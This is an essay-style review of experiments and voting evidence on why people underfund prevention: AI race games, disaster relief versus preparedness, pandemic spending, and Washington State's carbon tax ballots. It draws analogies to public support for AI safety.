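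In a 2012 experiment, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg tested how uncertainty affects cooperation in groups of ten. Uncertainty about the size of the losses did not significantly change people's behavior, but people were far less likely to cooperate when they didn't know the threshold for avoiding those losses.

AI safety looks much more like the version with an uncertain threshold. Nobody knows how much testing and research would be enough, or whether any amount would be. Jones's model has no threshold, and each extra dollar removes a little more risk. In this situation, voluntary payments will be too low even if people believe in the danger. A binding vote still works, because if all ten players in the example must pay €1, each gains €1.50.

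Talking may help people persist when they seem likely to miss the target. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players who could tell one another how they felt and what they expected did better than those who couldn't. The messages had no effect on committed free riders, but they helped cooperative players keep investing after their group had fallen behind.

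### Playing an AI company

Game theorists have modelled AI development as a race for years, but experiments with human players are new. In Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 people recruited online played in pairs as competing companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

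Depending on the version of the game, a company that won or tied after choosing Unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback that wiped out its earnings. A company that chose Unsafe in half the rounds ran half that risk.

In a race of average length (nine rounds) with the 60% risk, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each, while two who always chose Unsafe would average about 27. But a player who kept choosing Safe against a rival who chose Unsafe would earn only about 5 points, so a player who didn't trust her rival had good reason to choose Unsafe too.

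Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would take fewer risks when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people who liked gambling more would choose Unsafe more often. The data supported neither prediction. The rival's last move did predict an Unsafe choice, which is another case of conditional cooperation. Among players who were level in the race and had just chosen Safe themselves, the odds of switching to Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

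The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who had just chosen Safe were more likely to switch to Unsafe if they were behind, but this was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect of being behind is slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for all these patterns after their original predictions had failed, and warn that the patterns may not be causal.

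The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk. A real AI catastrophe would hurt everyone, including the careful company, so real developers may have even less reason to hold back. The experiment supports Jones's account of laboratories that keep racing because their rivals do, but because it is about the people who build AI, it can't show whether the public would pay to make them stop.

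Running such games with AI models is cheaper than with people, but *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which compares the two, advises caution about using models in place of people. A language model could choose Unsafe about as often as people do while misjudging the state of the race or reacting to the wording of the prompt.

### From five players to an electorate

The stakes in all these games are tiny, which is an obvious objection to them. Hauser's players received 50 cents for turning up and could earn at most another dollar, so leaving something for the next generation cost them about 50 cents. Hauser and colleagues reply that earlier studies found similar generosity in laboratories where the stakes were about ten times as high. This suggests that the results hold for stakes of about $10, but people might be more selfish when faced with a tax of several hundred dollars a year.

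The European students who played these games also aren't a cross-section of any electorate. Hauser's American online workers were more varied, but he and his colleagues excluded nearly half of their recruits for failing a quiz on the rules, whereas people who don't understand AI policy can still vote on it.

The known rules are a more serious problem. Players knew what they had to pay and what would happen if they didn't, and they had little reason to doubt that the pool would refill as promised. The games leave out the doubt about whether promises will be kept, which Jacobs and Matthews found so important for public spending. The success of the median vote shows that many people who trust the arrangement will sacrifice something for strangers who come later, but it gives no reason to expect the same from voters who think Congress will waste the money.

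Hauser and colleagues looked for support outside the laboratory and found that more democratic countries scored higher on an index of sustainable energy policy, even after allowing for income, corruption and several other differences. But countries also score higher on this index if their energy supply is reliable and affordable, which benefits today's voters. Democratic countries and countries that protect the environment may also have something else in common that the analysis missed.

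Finally, the games leave out politics. Players voted directly on how much to take, not for parties or candidates, and nobody could hire a lobbyist or advertise against restraint. Researchers could add some of this fairly easily. For example, they could pay an outsider a bonus for every unit the group takes, let her message the five players before they vote, and count how many pools survive.

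## Disaster and pandemic preparedness: do voters reward prevention?

Laboratory games leave out politics, but governments face a similar choice with floods and hurricanes. They can spend on levees before a flood or on payments to victims afterwards, and voters can judge them for either at the next election. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that American voters rewarded presidents for relief but not for preparedness.

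### Relief, preparedness and votes in US counties

Healy and Malhotra combined the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending on relief and preparedness in almost every American county. Relief included compensation for lost crops, grants to families and debris removal. Preparedness included flood defences, firefighter training and earthquake planning. For each election, they counted spending in the preceding three years.

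A simple comparison between counties would be misleading, because places that get many hurricanes may also differ in their politics. The researchers therefore looked at how the vote in each county changed as spending there changed. Their basic equation is

V = β₁D + β₂R + β₃P + β₄V′ + c + t

V is the vote share of the president's party in the county, and V′ is its share at the previous election. D, R and P are the logarithms of damage, relief spending and preparedness spending per person. The terms c and t account for permanent differences between counties and for anything that affected the whole country that year.

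In a version of the model that also included earlier preparedness spending, the coefficient on relief spending (β₂) was 0.454. This means that raising relief from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points in a county. The coefficient on preparedness spending (β₃) was slightly negative but not statistically distinguishable from zero. Even at the top of its margin of error, the reward for preparedness would be less than a sixth of the reward for relief.

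Presidents don't hand out relief at random, so some of the apparent reward could have another cause. Counties that had supported the president's party received more relief, although the equation controls for their vote in the previous election. In a separate study of elections from 1970 to 2006, Gasper and Reeves (2011) found that voters punished presidents and governors for severe weather damage but reacted far more strongly to the officials' response. Relief doesn't always prevent electoral losses, though. The federal government spent more than $94.8 billion on relief after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and Republicans still lost heavily in 2006 and 2008.

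Voters' failure to reward preparedness matters because the spending appears to prevent far more damage than it costs. Healy and Malhotra compared disaster damage in each county with what the government had spent on preparedness there over the previous two presidential terms. They estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending, about $6.7 million nationally, reduced damage in the next term by 0.105%, or $49.4 million. That is about $7.37 for each dollar spent. Including benefits after that term raised the estimate to about $15 per dollar, assuming that the defences lose 6% of their value each year and discounting future benefits by 4% a year.

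The $15 figure is uncertain. Allowing for chance, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about $3 to $27. It is also an average over past projects, so the next project might do less good if the government has already built the most useful ones. But even $3 would be a good return, and *The Preparedness Payoff*, a more recent report from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, puts the saving at $13.

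### An incumbent with a million dollars

Healy and Malhotra calculate that relief spending wins one additional vote per $27,000 or so, which means a president who spends $1 million on relief before an election can expect about 37 more votes. If she spends it on preparedness, she can expect no additional votes, although the country avoids about $15 million in damage. The damage estimate includes only damage avoided in later terms, when somebody else may be president.

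Federal spending between 1988 and 2004 is consistent with this incentive. The table shows spending per person in the three years before each election, in 2008 dollars.

| Election | Relief | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 |

The preparedness figures exclude a fire department grant programme that grew quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and mostly concerned terrorism. Including it raises the 2004 figure to $3.55, still about a nineteenth of relief spending. Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) officials told the researchers that relief spending grew partly because critics of the government's response to disasters around 1990 had focused on its failure to help victims.

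National Review's *Why We're So Bad at Preparing for Disasters* (2020) argues that politicians have little incentive to prevent disasters because voters notice flooded homes and tax bills, but not a disaster that never happens. Voters may even decide that the original warning was a scare story. A politician who neglects prevention might leave the problem to a successor, or get credit for rescuing people.

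### Why relief wins votes

Healy and Malhotra used the same data to test several explanations, including shortsightedness. Relief in the year before an election had about the same effect as relief over three years, so they concluded that shortsightedness probably wasn't the reason. But this shows only that voters don't forget relief within a single term. A levee's benefits come in later years no matter when the government builds it, so voters who discount the future would ignore it even in an election year.

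They found better evidence that relief wins votes because it reaches identifiable people. Voters rewarded payments to individuals, but not relief that helped a whole community, such as clearing debris. People benefit from clear roads almost immediately, so delay can't explain why that spending earned no votes. Preparedness spending has the same disadvantage, because nearly all of it goes to things a community shares. Only 0.4% of it went directly to individuals, far too little to show whether voters would reward preparedness payments made to them.

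Voters may also not know that the government has spent money on prevention. Healy and Malhotra expected the largest projects to be the easiest to notice, but found no reward for those either. However, they had no data on news coverage, and an expensive flood barrier can be less newsworthy than a small grant to a family whose house was ruined.

Publicity may make voters more likely to reward prevention. In the late 1990s, FEMA's Project Impact gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each to prepare for disasters with local businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats' vote share shifted 1.9 points more in their favour in participating counties than elsewhere. The counties also differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence that the programme won votes. Its end more clearly illustrates that success gives a programme little protection. People credited Project Impact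 with limiting the damage from an earthquake near Seattle in February 2001, and the Bush administration cancelled it the day the earthquake struck.

### What people say when somebody asks them

Election results can't show whether voters don't want prevention or want it but never hear that they got it. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short therefore surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023 for *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024). In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% wanted the reverse. Most Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also put prevention first.

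The researchers then described a governor running for re-election who had either increased taxes and cut other programmes to raise spending, or declined to raise it. Raising spending on prevention still helped the governor, and helped 3.3 times as much as raising spending on relief. It increased the share of respondents who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

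Gilens and colleagues conclude that the problem lies with institutions, not voters. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) quotes Short telling officials who expect voters to punish spending on prevention, "you are wrong". This goes further than the evidence, because the survey defined prevention as when the government "spends ahead to prevent a future disaster", which implies that the spending works. The survey also described relief without mentioning a flood, a victim or a payment, so it left out much of what makes relief popular in real elections.

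The evidence from actual votes is encouraging but thin. Between 1990 and 2022, voters approved 82% of the disaster-prevention referendums that state legislatures put on general election ballots, compared with about 75% of such referendums on all subjects. Only 11 were on prevention, so one more defeat would have erased the advantage. Still, the results show that voters will sometimes agree to pay for specific projects, such as $400 million worth of dams and flood control in New Jersey.

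The two studies are compatible if voters like prevention but seldom learn who provided it. Gilens and colleagues told respondents exactly what the governor had done, while Healy and Malhotra's voters had to find out for themselves. If this is the explanation, politicians should publicise their prevention work more. Many may not bother, because state legislators wrongly think their constituents care more about relief than prevention, according to other research that Gilens and colleagues cite.

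### How much do the costs and benefits matter?

In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino treat this as a sign that the public underinvests in preparedness, while Gilens and colleagues read it as strong support, because the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010. The median is probably too close to half to prove either reading, since someone who knows nothing about the subject might split the money evenly.

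Some respondents first read that more preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. On average, they gave preparedness about $5 million more than people who hadn't read this, a difference of a twentieth of the budget. So doubt or ignorance about whether prevention works reduces support, but reading about a large saving raised support only slightly.

In a second experiment, respondents considered a local dam that would reduce the damage from a flood by $20 million. Critics in the description objected that the river flooded only once every ten years. The cost was randomly set at $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. A dam that saves $2 million a year on average and lasts 50 years is worth nearly $28 million even at a 7% discount rate, so it was a good investment at all three prices. Most people leaned towards building it, but the sevenfold difference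 in cost barely affected average support, which was about 68 on a 100-point scale at the lowest price and 63 at the highest.

Patience seemed to matter more. The most patient respondents were six or seven points more supportive of the dam than the least patient, and gave preparedness about $2 million more of the budget. This supports shortsightedness as an explanation, but respondents described their own patience, and the research on long-term policies found that such descriptions can exaggerate its importance. General trust in politics predicted neither answer. Distrust can either lower or raise support for prevention, because someone who doubts that the government will build a good dam may also doubt that it will pay for the damage.

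### Informed voters can still fail to reward prevention

Politicians may neglect prevention even if voters are sensible and care about the future. Fox and Van Weelden, in *Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst*, model a policymaker who wants to keep her job. Voters can't see how able she is or what precautions she takes, so they judge her by what happens. If a catastrophe is unlikely enough, she neglects to prevent it and puts her effort elsewhere, although voters would be better off if she took precautions.

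An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a disaster that would kill a million people has a 1% chance of happening during a president's term, and careful preparation would reduce that to 0.5%. Preparation then saves 5,000 lives on average. But the term will almost certainly pass without a disaster, whether or not the president prepared. A voter who began by thinking the president equally likely to be careful or careless should then raise her estimate that the president was careful from 50% to 50.1%, which is far too small a change to affect her vote.

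Even when voters know about prevention spending, they may punish politicians for it. In the model in *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019), voters don't know politicians' motives. Although fully rational and certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention, they re-elect most of them and would punish any who spent more.

Voters can reasonably be suspicious of a large flood budget, because it may come from an honest politician who fears a flood or from a corrupt one who wants contracts for her friends. Suppose one politician in five is corrupt, every corrupt politician proposes a large budget, and only a tenth of the honest ones do. Then 71% of the politicians who propose large budgets are corrupt. An honest politician who knows this may keep her budget small to avoid looking corrupt, even though voters would benefit from a larger one.

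The governor experiment contradicts this prediction, since respondents rewarded the higher spender. They also didn't regard the risk of corruption as an especially good reason to prefer relief. But the governor was hypothetical, with no ties to the construction business to arouse suspicion, and respondents had been told that the spending was for prevention. A real governor's opponents would question both the governor's motives and the project. The model therefore still plausibly explains why politicians are cautious, and it fits the evidence from pension reform and petrol taxes that people withhold support when they doubt a government's promises.

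Independent experts could help voters judge whether a prevention budget is honest. *Experts and the politics of disaster prevention*, a commentary on the work of Gilens and colleagues, suggests that the lack of generally recognised experts on preparedness is part of the problem. Mendelberg replied that experts do exist, including at FEMA. Both may be right, since voters can't be reassured by experts they haven't heard of.

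### Does a disaster change people's minds?

Bechtel and Mannino found no sign that being harmed by a disaster has a lasting effect on people's support for preparedness, even though a disaster can show them the harm that a lack of preparation causes. People who said a disaster had affected their household in the past ten years were no more supportive of preparedness than anyone else. Official records of injuries and economic damage in respondents' home areas didn't predict their views either.

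A famous disaster can affect the whole country strongly but briefly. In January 2005, experts called the flood danger in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but the state took no large-scale action until Hurricane Katrina hit New Orleans that August. The following year, 64% of California voters approved borrowing $4.1 billion for flood control. The measure won 67% in Los Angeles County, which would gain little directly from most of the spending. Many voters were evidently willing to protect other people once they had seen a similar city flood.

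Attention seems to fade fairly quickly, even among the victims. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and other flood defences as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. The drop is partly because the later figure counts one answer instead of two, and some residents may have thought the repairs were going well. But New Orleans had already seen flood protection delayed after Hurricane Betsy in 1965. The government began improving the city's defences after that storm and planned to finish by 1978, but it postponed completion to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Katrina arrived.

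A disaster can get a programme started, but some preparations take decades and need funding long after most people have stopped thinking about the disaster. Politicians who want to use the brief period of public attention well should commit the later money at the start, for example by borrowing it or putting it in a trust fund.

### Pandemic preparedness after Covid

Covid affected nearly everybody and killed more than a million Americans, so it should have made the value of prevention very clear. Malhotra argued in Good Authority that the United States was badly equipped for a pandemic largely because politicians gain few or no votes by preparing for one.

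After the worst of the pandemic, much of the public thought the government had prepared too little. Gilens and colleagues found that even majorities of Trump voters, Republicans and people who distrusted the government or experts said it should have spent more before Covid arrived. In 2023, respondents were about as willing to spend on preventing public health disasters as on preventing natural ones, and they still put prevention ahead of relief.

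Between the two surveys, though, average support for more spending on disaster prevention fell by 6.6 points, compared with 3.0 points for relief. Prevention had led relief by four points in 2021, so most of that lead seems to have disappeared. People still preferred prevention when they had to choose.

Congress funded Covid relief more readily than pandemic prevention. In March 2021 it passed a $1.9 trillion relief law that sent most Americans a payment of up to $1,400. That September, the White House proposed spending $65.3 billion over seven to ten years on vaccines, tests, treatments and early warning for future pandemics, but Congress never funded the plan in full. It would have cost roughly $20 to $28 per American each year. The relief law cost 29 times as much as the whole plan, and Covid cost the economy more than ten times as much, by Jones's estimate.

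The comparison is somewhat unfair to Congress, because millions of people needed help immediately in 2021, while the next pandemic might have been decades away. Still, Congress didn't appropriate the money for the plan even though prevention had broad support, the recent losses were vast and the price was fairly small. The rejection doesn't show that voters opposed the plan, because most had probably never heard of it and few would have known how their own representative had acted.

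In August 2025, the US health department announced it was ending 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. mRNA technology had produced two of the main Covid vaccines, and it lets manufacturers adapt a vaccine quickly to a new virus. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that such vaccines didn't protect well enough against respiratory infections and that the money would go to other types. Many scientists disagreed. The dispute was about whether the vaccines worked, not whether another pandemic might come, so people who remember the same pandemic won't necessarily agree on how to prevent the next one.

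### From floods to AI

Politicians who invest in AI safety face most of the same problems, and their incentive to prevent the worst outcomes is even weaker. In the Fox and Van Weelden model, a careless policymaker risks losing her job if disaster strikes, but no voters would be left to punish her after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

No government could compensate people for human extinction, so politicians can't neglect that risk now and win votes later by helping the victims. But they can offer relief for other AI harms, for example by promising new jobs to workers displaced by AI. These workers are identifiable and could benefit fairly soon. If AI causes both job losses and a small risk of catastrophe, politicians may find it more rewarding to spend on helping displaced workers than on preventing catastrophe, much as they have favoured helping flood victims over building flood defences.

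AI safety differs from disaster preparedness mainly because the worst AI outcomes have no precedent. Californians who voted for levees had seen what happened in New Orleans, and Healy and Malhotra could estimate the value of preparedness because thousands of counties with different levels of it had suffered storms and floods. Nobody can similarly estimate how much damage a dollar of AI safety spending avoids. Smaller incidents can provide some evidence. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, researchers can study which safeguards would have stopped the agents, and voters can picture a larger cyberattack. But a voter who accepts that evidence may still doubt that AI could kill everyone, or that the same safeguards would prevent it.

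Regular public reports on the flaws that developers had fixed might ease voters' doubts and could make it easier for them to reward AI safety work. The governor experiment suggests that many voters would give credit for such work if they heard about it. But they would also need to believe that the flaws were dangerous, and unlike residents of a town that has flooded before, they would have no earlier loss to check the claim against.

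## Carbon pricing: visible costs, shared benefits and doubts about other countries

Climate policy requires much the same sacrifice as AI safety. People pay now, most of the benefit arrives decades later, and countries that paid nothing share in it. A carbon tax also makes the cost explicit by charging for each ton of carbon dioxide, and American voters have twice voted on whether to accept such a tax.

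Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024), in *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, found that 69% of people worldwide said they would give 1% of their income to fight global warming, and 89% wanted more political action. The survey covered close to 130,000 people in 125 countries, according to the project's website, Global Climate Change Survey.

The same people underestimated how willing others were, guessing on average that only 43% of their compatriots would give 1%. Our World in Data notes that people guessed too low in every country. Andre and colleagues also found that people were more willing to contribute if they expected others to, so some may hold back because they wrongly expect few others to contribute. In an earlier experiment, the same researchers told some American adults the true share of their fellow citizens who supported climate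 action. Those adults gave more to a climate cause and became more supportive of climate policies.

The 69% only pledged to contribute, and people tend to promise more than they pay. The question also didn't mention a tax, who would collect the money or how it would be spent. When Carbon Brief asked whether the result would hold for a carbon tax, the researchers replied that "one cannot simply equate" the two, and that support would depend on whether people thought the policy fair and effective and on who backed it in public. Eco-Business also published the interview, as *Why the global backing for climate action is 'underestimated'*.

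### Washington State votes twice

Voters in Washington State rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and another in 2018. The two would have charged emitters in much the same way but used the money very differently.

| | Initiative 732 (2016) | Initiative 1631 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Price per ton | $15, then $25 after a year, then rising by 3.5% a year plus inflation to $100 | $15, then rising by $2 a year plus inflation |
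| Use of the money | Lower sales tax, lower taxes on manufacturers, refunds for low-income workers | 70% for clean air and energy, 25% for water and forests, 5% for communities |
| Campaign spending in favour | $3.2 million | $16.4 million |
| Campaign spending against | $1.4 million | $31.6 million |
| Voted yes | 40.75% | 43.44% |

The economist Yoram Bauman led the 2016 campaign and hoped that tax cuts would attract moderates and conservatives. Most of the state's big environmental, labour and social justice groups opposed or declined to support his measure, partly because they wanted to spend the revenue on green jobs and poorer communities. They wrote the 2018 measure and called the charge a "fee".

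At first, either measure would have raised petrol prices only slightly. Burning a gallon of petrol releases about 8.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so a carbon price of $15 a ton adds about 13 cents a gallon. The Spokesman-Review's *Voters reject carbon fee in I-1631* put the increase at 12 cents, and Fortune (2018) reported that oil companies told voters it would be about 14. But the carbon price would have kept rising. *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?* (Anderson, Marinescu and Shor, 2019) puts the average at about $50 a ton over the life of the measures, which would cost $266 per person per year before any tax cuts or refunds. That is about $800 for a household of three, or 1% of an $80,000 income. Washington's voters therefore rejected roughly the same share of income that most people in the global survey said they would give up.

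### How wrong were the polls?

Support for carbon measures was highest in polls whose questions didn't mention a cost to voters. Before the 2018 vote, Naked Capitalism (2018) reported that almost 70% of Washington voters would support a measure to regulate carbon pollution, but regulation needn't involve a tax. In a 2016 survey cited by Anderson and colleagues, 50% of Americans supported taxing carbon-based fuels. In 2018, 68% supported making fossil-fuel companies pay a carbon tax. Opinion may have shifted in those two years, but the second question also allowed people to assume that somebody else would pay.

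Surveys that asked people how much they would pay came much closer. In 2016 the average American household was willing to pay $177 a year for a carbon tax, according to research cited in *A tragedy of the horizons?* (Silvi and Padilla Rosa, 2023). The Washington measures would eventually have cost a typical household several times that.

Polls on the 2016 measure itself also estimated its support fairly accurately. In the four polls listed in Ballotpedia's *Washington Carbon Emission Tax and Sales Tax Reduction, Initiative 732 (2016)*, support ranged from 34% to 51% and averaged 41.75%, one point above the result. A campaigner told the broadcaster OPB that people liked the initiative more as they heard more about it, and the polling firm Elway found that support rose from 34% in August to 40% in October. But 28% were still undecided in October, and the final yes share was barely higher than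 40%. Unless some supporters also changed their minds, almost all the undecided respondents who went on to vote on the measure must have voted no. Counting only the yes and no answers in a poll can therefore make such a measure look likely to pass.

Washington's 2018 carbon-pricing ballot measure did much worse than a national survey would suggest. On the eve of the election and on election day, Anderson and colleagues asked Americans about the measure, using its official wording. In their online sample, weighted to resemble the electorate, 67% said they would vote for it. Washington respondents were about 20 percentage points less supportive than people elsewhere with similar politics and backgrounds. They were no less supportive of eleven other environmental policies, such as funding renewable energy, so the researchers attributed the gap to the state's two campaigns.

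That estimate could easily be 10 points too high or too low. Little more than 2% of Americans live in Washington, so the estimate probably depends on fewer than a hundred people. The campaigns also changed several things at once. Voters heard opponents describe the "fee" as a $2.3 billion energy tax, and they knew that this time the vote would count. Anderson, Marinescu and Shor (2023) don't mention the 20 points in the abstract of their journal version, though they still warn there that surveys showing majority support can mislead.

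### Money, prices and ideology

Oil companies paid for most of the campaign against the 2018 measure. BP America alone gave $13.15 million, according to Ballotpedia's *Washington Initiative 1631, Carbon Emissions Fee Measure (2018)*. Advertising on that scale may well have changed votes. In California, initiatives that begin with 51% support typically end with 40% when opponents spend twice as much as supporters, according to research that Anderson and colleagues cite.

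But money can't be the whole explanation, because the 2016 campaign outspent its opponents by more than two to one and lost by a larger margin. Sightline Institute's *I-1631 Didn’t Pass, but Neither Do Most of Voters’ Tax or Fee* (2018) adds the simpler explanation that Washington voters usually reject taxes and fees of any kind.

Anderson and colleagues tried to measure how much the cost mattered by comparing more than 6,000 voting precincts. A carbon tax costs more where people drive to work and live in large homes. After allowing for ideology, income and many other differences, the researchers found fewer yes votes in those precincts. They modelled the share voting yes, s, as

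ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) = α × cost + everything else

and estimated α at about −1.15 for each $1,000 of yearly cost per person. Near an even split, an extra $100 a year would therefore lose about 3 percentage points.

The same equation can convert a vote share into dollars. A yes share of 43.44% gives ln(0.4344 ÷ 0.5656), or about −0.26, and dividing 0.26 by 1.15 gives about $230. The average voter behaved as though the 2018 measure would leave her $230 a year worse off. The researchers' figure, an average across precincts, is about $250. Since the tax would have cost $266, voters seem to have placed almost no value on clean energy, forests or a cooler planet. For the 2016 measure, the implied loss is even larger, at about $330 to $350 a year, although the measure would have returned most of the money. Many voters apparently didn't believe that the tax cuts would compensate them.

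These estimates are rough. The expected cost usually differed between precincts by only a few tens of dollars, so the researchers had to extrapolate from small differences to a charge of $266. Drivers and owners of large homes may also dislike carbon taxes for reasons the study did not control for. In the journal version, the researchers say only that higher energy costs "partly" explain the average voter's opposition.

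Ideology explains much more of the difference between precincts. Anderson and colleagues measured it from votes on twelve other ballot measures, such as those on gun laws and the minimum wage, and it accounted for about 90% of the variation in the carbon tax vote. Support in liberal precincts was 3.3 points higher for the 2018 measure than for the earlier one, while support in conservative precincts was slightly lower. In 2018 about 57% voted yes in King County, which includes Seattle, but the measure failed in most of the other 38 counties.

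Cost and ideology can both be important because they explain different parts of the result. Cost can explain why support was too low everywhere, even in places where most people were worried about the climate. But nearly every precinct faced similar costs, so they can't explain why Seattle voted differently from farming counties.

Washington's legislature passed a carbon price anyway in 2021, in the form of a limit on emissions with permits that companies buy, and it took effect in 2023. In November 2024, about 62% of voters rejected an initiative to repeal it. By then, revenue from the permits was funding projects that people could see, and repeal was now the change from the status quo. Anderson and colleagues had suggested that cautious voters prefer what they already have, which would help to explain both the earlier defeats and the failure of the repeal.

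### One state's share of the benefit

A selfish voter in Washington State had a good reason to vote against the carbon tax even if she was perfectly patient and trusted the government. The state has about 0.1% of the world's population, and estimates for 2015 put the worldwide damage from a ton of carbon dioxide at $11 to $105. If Washingtonians suffer an average share of that damage, avoiding a ton saves the whole state between 1 and 11 cents, while the tax would have charged them $15 per ton.

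The tax would have prevented free-riding among Washington residents, but the rest of the world could still have benefited from the state's emissions cuts without making its own. Opponents made a similar argument when they said the measure wouldn't reduce global emissions. The state's energy use released about 76 million tons of carbon dioxide in 2015, around 0.2% of the world total.

But more than 40% of voters said yes in both votes, so many either cared about people elsewhere or hoped that other states would follow. We also can't tell from the votes whether those who said no were thinking about other countries or just about petrol prices. Researchers have tried to find out with experiments that vary what other countries do.

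In *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design* (2013), Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve report a conjoint experiment in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between climate agreements that differed in the monthly cost to households, how countries shared the costs, how many countries took part and whether countries that missed their targets faced sanctions. People in all four countries preferred cheaper agreements, but also preferred agreements that included more countries and imposed a small penalty for missing targets.

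People may prefer a larger agreement because it seems fairer or because it would do more to limit warming, and Bechtel and Scheve thought both reasons played a part. But a conjoint experiment only measures which of two agreements people like more, so people who strongly prefer the larger one might still accept the smaller one if it were the only choice.

### Is free-riding the wrong explanation?

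Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020) that fear of free-riding explains little of climate politics. They found little evidence that governments act when others act and stop when others stop, as they would if they were mainly worried about free-riding. Many governments adopted climate policies without any treaty that could prevent free-riding, and others carried on after the United States refused to join the Kyoto Protocol.

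They think the main conflict is between people in the same country. Coal companies, oil companies and their workers lose from a carbon price, while makers of wind turbines and people who worry about the climate gain. Government policy depends on which side is stronger. Washington State fits this account well, because oil companies, an aluminium producer and the state's business association funded the opposition, and environmental groups split over how to spend the money.

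Amanda Kennard and Keith Schnakenberg replied in 2023 that such evidence doesn't rule out free-riding, because a free-riding country needn't copy its neighbours. Suppose each ton avoided is worth $100 to the world but only $5 to one country. If that country is selfish, it will make every cut that costs less than $5 a ton and no others, however much its neighbours cut. Its policy would look independent of everyone else's but would still be far too weak.

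This objection is correct but incomplete. Aklin and Mildenberger's evidence counts against the idea that countries act only together, but a simple model of selfish countries never predicted that they would. Both explanations can also be true at once, since free-riding can keep the national benefit of a policy small, which makes the policy easier for a domestic industry to defeat.

Opinion surveys measure voters' views more directly. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz found in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014), which covered the United States and 25 other countries, that few people wanted their country to limit its use of fossil fuels only if others did the same. People were much more willing to punish polluting countries with economic sanctions or public criticism. Liam Beiser-McGrath and Thomas Bernauer studied Americans and Chinese in *Commitment Failures Are Unlikely to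 Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement* (2019) and didn't find that people stopped supporting the agreement when other countries broke their promises.

The same two researchers got a less reassuring result when they asked about a tax. In *Could Revenue Recycling Make Effective Carbon Taxation Politically Feasible?* (2019), they estimated that taxes of up to $50 to $70 a ton could win majority support in Germany and the United States if the government used the money well, but only if other industrialised countries adopted similar taxes. A tax raises the price of a respondent's petrol, while supporting a treaty has no cost she can see. She may also worry that a tax will drive factories to countries without one.

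Voters may also care more about whether their neighbours contribute than about whether foreign governments do. Silvi and Padilla Rosa found that Americans who thought other people wouldn't pay to protect the environment were about 13 points less likely to support a carbon tax, after allowing for party, trust and belief in climate change. This resembles the conditional cooperation seen in laboratory games, but people who dislike a tax may also assume that everyone else dislikes it.

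The evidence that voters withdraw support because other countries free-ride is fairly weak. Voters prefer joint action with other countries, especially when they have to pay, but many will accept national action without it. An industry that wants to defeat a tax can still persuade some voters that their sacrifice is pointless, but their objection is then doubt that the tax will work rather than resentment of free-riding.

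### Paying later and paying more each year

Silvi and Padilla Rosa asked whether people would accept a carbon tax more readily if it started later. In summer 2021 they showed 1,000 American adults a tax that would begin that year, in 2024 or in 2027. Each respondent voted on four versions of the tax, from cheap to expensive, and saw an estimate of what it would cost a household with their income.

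At the same tax rate, support was about 7 points higher for a start in three years and 9 points higher for a start in six than for an immediate start. Part of the appeal of a delay is a lower total bill, since someone who starts paying in 2024 pays for three fewer years than someone who starts in 2021. The researchers also set higher rates for the later taxes, because a delay leaves less time to cut emissions. The highest rate was $80 a ton for an immediate start, $100 for 2024 and $130 for 2027. With these increases included, the 2024 start was the most popular, but the differences between the dates could have been due to chance.

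Bechtel, Scheve and Evert van Lieshout seem to have found the opposite in *Constant Carbon Pricing Increases Support for Climate Action Compared to Ramping Up Costs Over Time* (2020). They asked people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States about costs that stayed the same each year and costs that started low and rose, with the same average. Majorities in all four countries supported constant costs, while rising costs had little support.

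This example uses invented numbers to show how the results fit together. It compares four ways of paying a tax over ten years for a fairly impatient person with a 7% discount rate.

| Payment plan | Total paid | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| $300 every year | $3,000 | $2,107 |
| $120 in the first year, rising by $40 a year | $3,000 | $1,951 |
| Nothing for three years, then $300 a year | $2,100 | $1,320 |
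| Nothing for three years, then $429 a year | $3,000 | $1,885 |

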